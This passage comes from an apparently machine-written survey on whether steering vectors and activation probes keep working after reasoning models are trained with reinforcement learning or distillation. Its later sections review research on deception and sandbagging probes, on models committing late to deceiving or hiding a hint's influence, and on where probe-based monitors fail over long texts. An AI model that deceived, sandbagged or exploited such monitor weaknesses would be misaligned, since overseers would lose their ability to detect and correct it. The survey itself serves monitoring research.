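The vector cut the rate of reflection words by 58% in the source model, 46% in DeepScaleR and 25% in Nemotron, so it clearly still worked after reinforcement learning, though its proportional effect was smaller. Nemotron's smaller drop could mean that its long training run had changed the direction or the strength needed to steer along it. Zhuang and colleagues used a strength chosen for the source model and didn't fit new vectors on the two successors, so the results don't show how much better a refitted vector would have worked.

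The word counts are better evidence than the accuracy scores. Zhuang and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, so a vector that shortens the reasoning can raise accuracy just by letting more answers finish. The limit strongly affects the score. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the source model's accuracy without steering fell to 18.2%.

Their tests also show that a vector can look useless at the wrong strength. Under the shorter limit, a vector from an earlier method, scaled to length 1, raised the source model's accuracy by only one point at a strength of −1, but from 18.2% to 42.6% at −100. These numbers don't apply directly to the Llama models, whose activations have a different scale, but they show why a failure is hard to interpret when the strength hasn't been calibrated.

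Steering succeeded here after reinforcement learning but failed after distillation in Liu and Sreedhar's work, and a difference in output format could explain the contrast even if the training method had no effect. All three Qwen models write long chains of thought, and reflection is a behavior that the source model already had and reinforcement learning kept. Liu and Sreedhar transferred their bias direction from a model that answers directly to one that reasons first.

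### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) froze a model's weights, added one vector at each layer, and trained only those vectors with a reward for correct mathematical answers. The later study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used the same method rather than computing vectors by comparing activations. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for full training.

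Sinii and colleagues then transferred vectors between versions of the same model. The table shows the improvement from the transferred vectors divided by the improvement from the model's own vectors. A value of 1 means both worked equally well, and a negative value means the transferred vectors made performance worse.

| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
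| Base to Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct to Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math to Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

The first row matters most for reusing a vector, because developers make an Instruct model by training the base model further. In all three families, vectors kept more of their benefit when moved from the base model to the Instruct model than in the other direction. One possible reason is that instruction tuning preserves what the base model could do and adds new behaviour, so vectors fitted on the Instruct model may rely on features that the base model lacks. Vectors from the base models kept only about a third of their benefit in the Math models, which had extensive further pretraining on mathematical text.

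Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the directions associated with better mathematics. The first row supports this, but the average over all 14 transfers is only 0.37, and one transfer made the model worse. Some of the benefit that transfers could also come from a better opening word. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", and putting "To" after each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of that vector's gain. A preference for a good opening word could transfer easily between related models even if the directions for reasoning changed. The transfer test used vectors at every layer, so it doesn't separate the effect of the opening word from that of preserved reasoning directions.

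The models in the table differ by instruction tuning or further pretraining, so the experiment doesn't measure how well vectors still work after a model is trained with reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning produced the vectors.

### Steering that is already in place when training begins

A developer can also build steering into the weights before further training. The model then trains with the steering in place and can learn to compensate for it, which a model steered only after training has had no chance to do.

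Besides the refusal edit described earlier, Glass and colleagues tested an edit that made answers shorter. The effects of both edits survived RLHF almost completely. SFT brought back most of the refusals. It left answers short in three of the five models but mostly or completely undid the shortening in the other two.

Glass and colleagues warn against reading this result as a clear advantage for reinforcement learning, because the two methods used different datasets and settings. SFT directly taught the model to refuse again by training it on written refusals, whereas the reward model in RLHF could discourage harmful answers only when the model produced them. Glass and colleagues conclude that whether the effect of steering survives depends on how strongly training pushes against the steered behaviour, and they recommend testing that behaviour again after any further training.

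### Steerability at each stage of OLMo 3

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) introduces a trained method for steering honesty and measures how well the method steers the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models at each stage of post-training. Higher scores mean better steering at that stage, but they don't show whether a vector from an earlier stage still works.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
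|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

DPO lowered the score in both lines. Reinforcement learning then lowered it further in the Instruct line but raised it more than fivefold in the Think line. *AntiPaSTO* suggests that the safety data in the Instruct line taught the model to detect and block attempts to change its persona, but the scores alone can't confirm this hypothesis. The large swings in the Think line could not have been predicted from the small rotation of the evaluation-awareness direction after SFT, though that direction concerned a different concept. Because reinforcement learning changed the score in opposite directions in the two lines, knowing that a model went through it is a poor guide to whether the model will be easier or harder to steer.

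## What does the comparison of distilled and RL-trained reasoning models show?

In the largest comparison so far, adding learned vectors to base models recovered about 76% of the performance gained through reinforcement learning and about 11% of the gain from distillation. This suggests that reinforcement learning relies more on what the base model can already do than distillation does, although the two groups of models differ in more than their training method. The comparison doesn't show whether a probe fitted before training would still work afterward.

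Public reasoning models all write out long chains of thought, but some learned to do so by imitating a teacher model and others from rewards for their own answers. Comparing the two groups looks like a natural experiment, since a difference between them might come from the training method rather than from long reasoning in general.

### How developers trained these models

The distilled R1 models learned from about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 samples of other tasks, such as writing and role-playing, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek collected this data partway through training R1. A checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning wrote candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept the best, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. The distilled models therefore imitate text influenced by reinforcement learning.

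*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using PPO with no SFT beforehand and no KL penalty. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. At each step, the model wrote 64 answers to each of 128 problems, followed by one weight update at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The largest model trained for 1,100 steps on about 129,000 problems, then for 100 more on the roughly 13,000 that were still hardest for it.

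QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning. According to its model card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, both followed the pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B. A Qwen blog post quoted in a discussion on Hugging Face describes two stages of reinforcement learning. The first rewarded correct mathematical answers and code that passed its tests, and the second trained general abilities. Alibaba (2025) adds that some of the rewards came from a general reward model.

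### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn a base model into a reasoning model without changing its weights. Their first version covered five pairs of base and reasoning models, and a 2026 revision for the ICML conference covers nine. The method in the revision has four steps:

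1. **Sort the reasoning into categories.** The researchers collected reasoning traces on 12,102 exam questions and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. It had only 5 to 50 features, of which at most three could be active in a sentence, so each feature served as a category of reasoning step. A language model named the categories from examples, with titles such as "Problem Restatement" and "Answer Declaration".
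2. **Find where the two models differ.** They ran the base model over the reasoning model's text and marked every token that wasn't the base model's first choice. The autoencoder assigned each marked token to a category.
3. **Train a vector for each category.** They adjusted the vectors to make the reasoning model's tokens more likely at the marked positions, while the base model's weights stayed frozen. A small network learned how strongly to apply each vector.
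4. **Let the steered base model answer.** As the base model writes, a classifier decides when to add a vector and which one.

At a steered token in category c, the activation h becomes

h + α(h, c)·v_c

where v_c is the category's vector and α is the strength that the small network sets. The strength depends on the context, so this is more flexible than adding a constant vector. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, fifteen vectors contain about 61,000 numbers, while the first layer of the strength network alone has about 2.1 million weights.

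The categories seem reasonably stable. Venhoff and colleagues trained five autoencoders with different random seeds on the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model. On average, 93% of the features in one had a match in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A person also labelled the fifteen categories without seeing the language model's titles, and these labels matched the titles fully for eight categories and partly for six.

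The main result is the share of the performance gap that steering recovers:

(accuracy of steered base − accuracy of base) / (accuracy of reasoning model − accuracy of base)

If the base model scores 60%, the steered base 75% and the reasoning model 80%, steering has recovered 75% of the gap.

### Results for the nine pairs

According to the conference abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steering recovered roughly 76% of the gap in the four pairs trained with reinforcement learning and 11% in the four distilled pairs. The category vectors also had a much lower loss on the purely RL-trained models, meaning they predicted those models' tokens better.

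The pairs trained with reinforcement learning also needed fewer interventions. The table shows the average share of tokens that the method steered on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH500).

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 8.8% | 4.9% |
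| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 11.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill | SFT | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill | SFT | 17.6% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | SFT | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | SFT | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ | SFT and RL | 28.6% | 22.7% |

The three 32-billion-parameter pairs make the fairest comparison because they share a base model. On competition problems, the method steered 12% of tokens for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 23% for the distilled model. The share for QwQ was close to that for the distilled model, even though reinforcement learning was a large part of QwQ's training. However, the average strength setting was higher for Open-Reasoner-Zero (10) than for the distilled model (5). The vectors may differ in length, so these settings don't show which model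 required stronger steering.

The share of steered tokens depended on model size as well as training method. On competition problems, it was nearly constant across the smaller models in each group and about twice as high at 32 billion parameters. The largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model therefore needed about as much steering as the three smaller distilled models.

One example problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong without steering. When steered with vectors trained on Open-Reasoner-Zero's text, it first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gave the correct answer of 17.

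### An earlier version disagreed about distillation

In 2025, Venhoff and colleagues suggested that distillation, like reinforcement learning, may mainly teach a model when to use skills it already has. In their 2026 revision of the paper, they conclude that distillation gives the model new skills. The earlier results on competition problems show why they first saw the two methods as similar.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
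|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

Steering recovered more than half of the gap in the two larger distilled pairs. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have less clean steering directions, but the two smaller pairs also used different kinds of base model. One had been trained further on mathematics, and the other was from the Llama family.

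These figures are noisy. Qwen2.5-32B appears in two rows, and its score differs by 4 percentage points between them. On grade-school problems, the gaps in the Qwen pairs were under 4 points, so the recovered share means little. For example, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model recovered 82% of its gap by gaining 1.8 points.

The earlier method also let the reasoning model influence the wording of the answer as well as the timing of the steering. At each steered token, the method tried several strengths and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. In the revision, the small network sets the strength and the base model gets a plainer prompt, so it is the cleaner test. But if a change of method can affect the result for distilled models this much, a recovery of 11% is weak evidence that the base models lack the skills, because these particular vectors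 may be unable to bring them out.

A control experiment in the earlier version also complicates the claim that the timing of each skill is what matters. For the QwQ pair, Venhoff and colleagues tried a single general vector, trained on randomly chosen stretches of QwQ's reasoning. It raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, nearly two-thirds of the full method's improvement. Combining it with randomly chosen categories gave 77.8%, and with random vectors, 77.2%. Using the right vectors at the right times added about 7 points more. Much of the gain therefore came from a general change, as in Cai and colleagues' experiments with constant vectors.

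### Why a lower loss is hard to interpret

The revision presents the vectors' loss and the recovered gap as two independent findings, but the steered models use those same vectors. Both results may also depend on how close the reasoning model's text is to what the base model would have written.

Suppose the base model gives the reasoning model's next token a probability of 0.30 in one case and 0.01 in another. A steering vector multiplies the odds of that token by five in both cases.

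| | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Unfamiliar text | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 3.03 |

The vector changed the odds by the same factor on both texts and reduced the loss more on the unfamiliar text, but the final loss was still eight times as high there. A low final loss can therefore result from a low starting loss, even if the base model's directions are equally useful in both cases.

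Models trained with reinforcement learning probably have this easier starting point. In Huan and colleagues' comparison, token ranks changed about a tenth as much after GRPO as after SFT. *SRFT* (2025), which used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base for both methods, similarly found that SFT changed token probabilities throughout the response, while reinforcement learning changed them for only a small subset of tokens that mostly excluded numbers and proof statements.

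The categories of steered behavior are consistent with this. For the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model, the most frequently steered category on competition problems was "Performing Calculations", which base models do routinely. For the smallest distilled model, it was "Metacognitive Self-Prompts", in which a model comments on its own reasoning.

The comparison suggests that adding a small set of vectors to a base model can make it behave much like one trained with reinforcement learning, but that this works less well for matching distilled models. The reason could be that distilled models have new skills, or only that their text is less like the base model's own.

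### An existing safety probe is a different test

Venhoff and colleagues trained new vectors and added them to the base model. They didn't apply an existing truthfulness or harmfulness probe to either the distilled or the RL-trained models.

Good recovery with steering doesn't guarantee that a frozen probe works. If reinforcement learning only added a constant vector, steering could recover the whole gap, but the probe's old threshold could still be badly wrong.

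A frozen probe can still work when recovery is poor. For example, distillation could add new reasoning skills in directions orthogonal to an old harmfulness probe, which would leave the probe's scores unchanged. Tsatsos tested frozen probes for unsafe requests on distilled models, and they kept nearly all their AUROC. Steering results on distilled models were mixed. A backtracking vector from the base model worked, but a bias direction from a related chat model didn't.

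### Probes for correct answers, layer by layer

Rahman and colleagues refitted probes at each layer to predict whether the model's answer to a mathematical problem was right. They found that the probes tended to be more accurate after reinforcement learning than after SFT, and take the higher accuracy as a sign of better-organised representations.

Probe accuracy can be misleading here because it depends on how often the model is right. If one model answers 90% of the problems correctly and another 60%, a probe that always predicts "correct" is 90% accurate on the first and 60% accurate on the second without using the models' activations at all. Rahman and colleagues set out to explain why models trained with reinforcement learning do better at mathematics, so their comparison may have this problem unless each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Measuring the probes by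 AUROC instead of accuracy would avoid it.

They also replaced the output of individual layers with its average. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, this did more damage in deeper layers, while in the SFT models the damage was about equal across layers. This difference could affect where a steering vector works best, but it doesn't show that any concept direction has moved.

A third measurement was how much the length of a model's answers varied when it tried the same problem repeatedly. It showed no consistent difference between the two methods. Some RL-trained models varied more than their SFT counterparts, but others were very consistent. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the whole training process may affect this variation more than the choice between the two methods does. The same could be true of their other results, and the study is much weaker evidence than the nine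 pairs.

### What else differs between the two groups

| Difference | Distilled R1 models | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher data | Text from a stronger model | The model's own answers | Imitation can bring in unfamiliar text and new skills |
| Amount of training | About 800,000 samples | 1,200 updates in the largest model | More training can move activations further |
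| Starting checkpoint | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama | Qwen2.5 only | Some base models may be easier to steer |
| Mathematical pretraining | Extra in the smallest model | No specialised mathematics base | The base model may already have more of the skills |
| Trace length | Copied from R1 | Grew during training | Longer traces are harder to reproduce by steering |

Comparing only the 32-billion-parameter models removes the differences in starting checkpoint and mathematical pretraining. The other three remain.

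Distilled and RL-trained models differ in how much they learned as well as how much training they received. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), DeepSeek's distilled models did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. A distilled model may therefore have gained more skill for the vectors to reproduce.

Trace length can also affect the vectors' training data, because Venhoff and colleagues cut off the training traces at 2,048 tokens. If a distilled model was still reasoning at that point, the data came mostly from the beginnings of its traces and included fewer examples of the model checking its work and reaching an answer.

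### A matched experiment

A researcher could remove these differences by training three copies of one general base model on the same problems:

1. The first copy learns through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers.
2. The second copy learns through SFT on correct answers that the first copy wrote at the end of its training.
3. The third copy learns through SFT on a stronger model's correct answers, chosen to match the lengths of the first copy's answers.

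The first two copies learn to write similar text by different methods, so a difference between them would suggest an effect of the method. A difference between the second and third would suggest an effect of the teacher, because those copies learn from different text by the same method. If *RL's Razor* is right that closeness to the model's original outputs matters most, the first two copies should be similar and the third should differ from both.

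The researcher would save checkpoints throughout training and compare copies with equal accuracy on new problems. The learning rate and number of updates should also match as closely as possible. The SFT runs needn't be as large as DeepSeek's. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) finds that the size of the SFT dataset still matters, but cites studies reporting strong reasoning after SFT on only about 1,000 samples.

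For the probes, the researcher would fit truthfulness and harmfulness directions on the base model before training and apply them unchanged to all three copies. All three should be given the same texts, so that differences in their own outputs can't affect the scores. The results should include the AUROC, the false alarms at the old threshold and the performance of a refitted probe. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much runs of the same method differ.

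Huan and colleagues have already trained models close to this design, but their SFT learning rate was fifty times higher, and none of their SFT models was trained on the GRPO model's answers.

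## Can a probe fitted on short text read a long chain of thought?

A probe fitted on short text can fail on long text even when the model's weights haven't changed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe that averages its score over all the tokens of a prompt. It missed 14% of cyber-attack requests in short prompts and 99% of those hidden in very long ones. Probes fitted on reasoning traces do better, particularly if they learn which tokens to read.

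Training a model to reason changes its weights and makes its outputs much longer. If a probe fitted before this training fails afterward, either change could be responsible.

### A two-by-two test

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on the starting model's activations for short answers, trains the model with reinforcement learning, and then applies the probe to the trained model's chains of thought. To separate the two changes, she can run the frozen probe in four conditions. The accuracies in this table are invented:

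| | Short text | Long trace |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 70% |
| Trained model | 85% | 60% |

Accuracy falls by 30 percentage points from the first cell (old weights, short text) to the last (new weights, long traces), and training accounts for only part of the drop. Moving from short text to long traces lowers accuracy by 20 points with the old weights, and the new weights lower it by 5 points on short text. The remaining 5 points come from the combination, because the new weights lower accuracy by 10 points on long traces. Averaging over the two possible orders of change assigns 22.5 points to the text and 7.5 to the weights.

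Both models have to process the same trace, so that only their weights differ. The researcher saves the trained model's text and feeds it to the starting model token by token, recording the activations without letting the starting model generate anything. This is called teacher forcing.

If the probe's accuracy on the starting model's long traces is already 50%, no better than guessing, the new weights can't make it any worse. Training would then look harmless, even if the new weights would reduce the accuracy of a probe that worked on long traces. The researcher would need to fit such a probe on the starting model's activations before testing the effect of the new weights.

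The test also works better for concepts like harmful content than for deception. Harmful content is a property of the text, so the label stays the same whichever model processes it. But the starting model isn't deceiving anyone when it processes a misleading trace that another model wrote, so a low deception score in that cell could be correct.

To compare reinforcement learning with SFT, the researcher would add an SFT model and a set of its traces, which gives nine combinations of model and text. The text is the cause if accuracy falls on the SFT model's traces no matter which model processes them, and the weights are the cause if accuracy falls for the SFT model on every kind of text.

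### When only the text changes

In a small study posted on an online forum in 2026, the author kept the weights fixed and changed only the dataset. The author used five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three deception datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. One dataset had role-played dialogues, another had simulated insider trading, and the third had sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The author averaged each model's activations over the response and fitted a logistic regression probe on one dataset at a time.

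The probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes fitted on role-play scored only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. Reversing the scores would have raised these figures to between 0.73 and 0.84, but an auditor would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse them.

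The format of the data may explain the reversal, since the role-play examples are free conversation and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests that the probe relied partly on wording or layout.

One of the study's datasets had only 171 dialogues, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the responses, so the small models were processing another model's deception. The results show that a change of text can ruin a probe, but they don't show how much long reasoning degrades one, because none of the tests used long chains of thought.

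In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained one network to describe activations from Qwen3-1.7B in words and another to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. The training text came from web pages and chats. The rebuilt activations explained 63% of the variance in the originals on new web pages and chats, but only 30% at 456 positions in reasoning traces.

This system isn't a linear probe, and part of the drop in the score could come from how it is calculated. The calculation divides the error by the spread of the activations, so if the reasoning activations varied less than the others, an error of the same size would give a lower score.

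### What is different about a long trace

A chain of thought contains many statements that the model doesn't end up endorsing. A proof by contradiction starts by assuming something false, and a model may quote a false claim in order to refute it. A truth probe can correctly detect these false statements and still misclassify the whole trace.

Deceptive traces may contain more reversals than honest ones. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to compare traces that led to honest recommendations with traces that led to deceptive ones. Asked which trace in each pair was more consistent from its opening to its final decision, Gemini chose the honest one 68% of the time on average. A deceptive trace may therefore begin with honest-sounding reasoning, which lowers its average deception score.

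The decision to deceive can also come late. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for the sentence at which a trace becomes committed to deception. They gave three distilled R1 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B five tasks in which misleading someone is advantageous, such as selling a car with hidden defects. They stopped each trace after a chosen sentence and had the model continue it 50 times. They counted a rise of more than 0.3 in the share of deceptive continuations as a commitment. For example, a sentence would qualify if 10 of 50 continuations were deceptive before it and 30 of 50 after it, a rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

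The first such commitment came 57% to 67% of the way through the trace on average, depending on the model. But only 16% to 58% of the deceptive traces had one. In the others, the rate may have risen gradually or been high from the start.

A single label for a whole trace is misleading when the model commits to deception late. Suppose the model commits 60% of the way through a 2,000-token trace. If every token is labeled "deceptive", the probe trains on 1,200 tokens from before the commitment, and some of these may be indistinguishable from the start of an honest trace.

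Merrill and Srivastava instead labelled individual sentence boundaries and trained classifiers to predict which ones were commitments. They fitted the classifiers on the reasoning models' own traces from four tasks and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used the final-layer activation at the most recent token reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71, while those based on word counts reached at most 0.54. Compressing the activations and adding information about which tokens the attention heads attended to gave 0.70 to 0.76.

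The activations therefore contain a signal that transfers between tasks better than the wording does. But these classifiers were boosted decision trees, so a linear probe might do worse. The labels are also imperfect, because in a maze task, any advice that wasn't on a shortest path counted as deceptive, even if it was just a mistake.

More detailed labels don't guarantee a useful probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares two ways of training a probe to find the step where a solution goes wrong. The first labels every step with the correctness of the final answer, and the second labels each step with the share of continuations from it that reached the right answer. The second probe scored higher overall, but about two thirds of its evaluations used traces from its own training data. Both probes did worse than a simple rule based on length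 in all 20 runs.

### Last token, average, maximum or attention

A linear probe gives one score per token, so judging a whole trace requires reducing thousands of scores to one. The simplest choices are to use only the last token's score, average all the scores, or take the highest one. A compromise is to average the scores over a short moving window and take the highest average.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and a trace has 1,000 tokens. In the first row of this table, 20 consecutive tokens score +5 because the model is planning a deception. In the second, one token scores +5 by accident. All other tokens score −1.

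| Trace | Last token | Average | Maximum | Highest 10-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive passage of 20 tokens | −1 | −0.88 | +5 | +5 |
| One stray token | −1 | −0.99 | +5 | −0.4 |

Scoring by the last token or the average misses the deceptive passage, and scoring by the maximum gives a false positive on the stray token. The moving window classifies both correctly, though it would also flag a 20-token quotation of someone else's lie.

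The maximum token score becomes less reliable as the text gets longer. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 50 tokens has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. For 5,000 tokens, the chance is 99.3%. The scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real increase would be slower.

An attention probe learns which tokens to use. It has one vector q that sets how much weight each token gets and another vector v that sets what the token contributes. For activations h₁ to hₙ, the score is

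Σ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hₖ)

If q is zero, every token gets equal weight and the score is an ordinary average. If q·h is much larger for one token than for the rest, the score depends almost entirely on that token. An attention probe could learn to give more weight to conclusions than to discarded ideas if its training data contain both.

Kramár and colleagues compared these approaches for detecting cyber-attack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fitted most of the probes without long prompts. In their long test prompts, a request came before, after or between large amounts of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

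| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of several maxima | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, fitted on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

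The results match the invented example. The two probes that took a weighted or unweighted average over the whole prompt missed most of the long attacks, and the two based on maxima raised many false alarms. Attention within short windows avoided both problems. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds on short prompts, so the table can't show whether the linear average could no longer rank long prompts or only needed a new threshold. Only the first two probes in the table are linear, because the last four first pass each activation through a small neural network.

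These prompts are an extreme case of dilution, with a short attack request among a million tokens of unrelated code. A reasoning trace is much shorter and mostly stays on one subject, so averaging over it may do less damage. But traces pose another problem, because they include statements that the model later withdraws.

### Reading an answer before the model states it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that learned attention made a large difference. They studied when a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question becomes readable from its activations. For each model, they fitted probes on its own reasoning traces, cutting the traces off at random points so that the probes would work at any position. They then averaged accuracy over all positions in each trace and over all questions.

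For DeepSeek-R1, the best attention probe predicted the model's final answer with 87.98% accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual four-option questions. The best linear probe that read a single token reached 31.85%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, so the attention probe's extra flexibility alone doesn't explain its higher accuracy.

Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model's answer isn't readable at every token, so a probe has to use the earlier tokens where it is. This is plausible, but the size of the gap between attention and linear probes may also depend on tuning. The team chose the training settings by testing attention probes, whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% across settings, and used the best settings for the linear probe. They also don't report a linear probe that averages over tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain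 came from learning which tokens to weight and how much from using more than one token.

The attention probes were less accurate on smaller models, at 55% for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion. R1 went through reinforcement learning and the smaller models through SFT, but this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the training method because R1 also has 671 billion parameters and the probes used different training settings.

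The probes were also less accurate on harder questions. When Boppana and colleagues applied the MMLU probes unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS-120B. Training the probes further on 19 GPQA questions barely changed these figures.

A probe may score low early in the reasoning on a hard question because the model hasn't settled on an answer yet. To check this, Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted the final answer from the written reasoning alone. On MMLU, the probe could often predict R1's answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. They call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding. On GPQA, the probe and Gemini improved at nearly the same rate, so R1 was probably still working out the answer.

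Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, reports in its summary *Reasoning Theater* that stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA, it cut token use by 33% with no loss of accuracy. An attention probe can therefore work well in the middle of a long trace if its training included such traces. The study didn't test a probe fitted on short text or on an earlier version of the model.

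### Information that disappears in the middle

The best place to read a concept may be before or after the reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied motivated reasoning, in which a hint changes the model's answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If a model switched to the hinted option, they labelled its reasoning as motivated. They fitted probes on each model's activations, either just before the reasoning began or at its last token.

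The probes predicted motivated cases with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 before the model had written any reasoning. They did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which read the full chain of thought, at the harder task of separating models that followed the hint from those that would have given the same answer anyway. Probes at the last token did better than GPT-5 nano. All of these probes were nonlinear, and Mirtaheri and Belkin report that linear ones did worse.

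They also tested whether a probe could recover which option the hint had suggested. In one set of runs with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% at the end. They built a separate dataset for each position, so the drop probably doesn't come from testing a probe on positions it wasn't trained on. The attention heads could still retrieve the hint from the prompt, but the probe couldn't recover the suggested option from the activation at a single token in the middle.

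A probe that reads only the middle of a trace could therefore miss a hint that affects the answer, and an average over all the tokens would include many uninformative ones. Reading the last token avoids both problems, at least for a decision the model is about to output. It works less well for something that came up earlier in the trace and was dropped.

Another option is to ask a question after the reasoning and read the activations there. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with deception probes, using a follow-up question about an answer the model has already given. The paper compares results with the earlier reasoning kept in the context and with it removed, for two families of large models, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3. Keeping the reasoning improved the ranking for every probe, though the gain was negligible for two of the probes on Kimi K3. A long trace can therefore help a probe that reads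 a short passage after it.

The threshold remained a problem in some models. In Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, two types of probe flagged 20% to 97% of the honest answers as lies. One of these types, at its own threshold, caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of the honest answers in Kimi K3, Nemotron-3 Super and Ultra, and the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

### From the starting model to the trained model's traces

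No published study appears to have measured one frozen probe in all four conditions of the two-by-two test. The studies of Gemini, performative reasoning, motivated reasoning and deceptive commitment each fitted and tested their probes on the same version of a model. The frozen-probe tests described earlier changed the model's weights but mostly used ordinary prompts.

*Drop the Act* (2026) comes closest to testing a base model on a trained model's traces. The researchers fitted an attention probe on the base model's own reasoning to estimate whether each step was performative, then trained a copy of the model with reinforcement learning. Whenever the copy wrote an answer, they ran the text through the unchanged base model and applied the probe to its activations.

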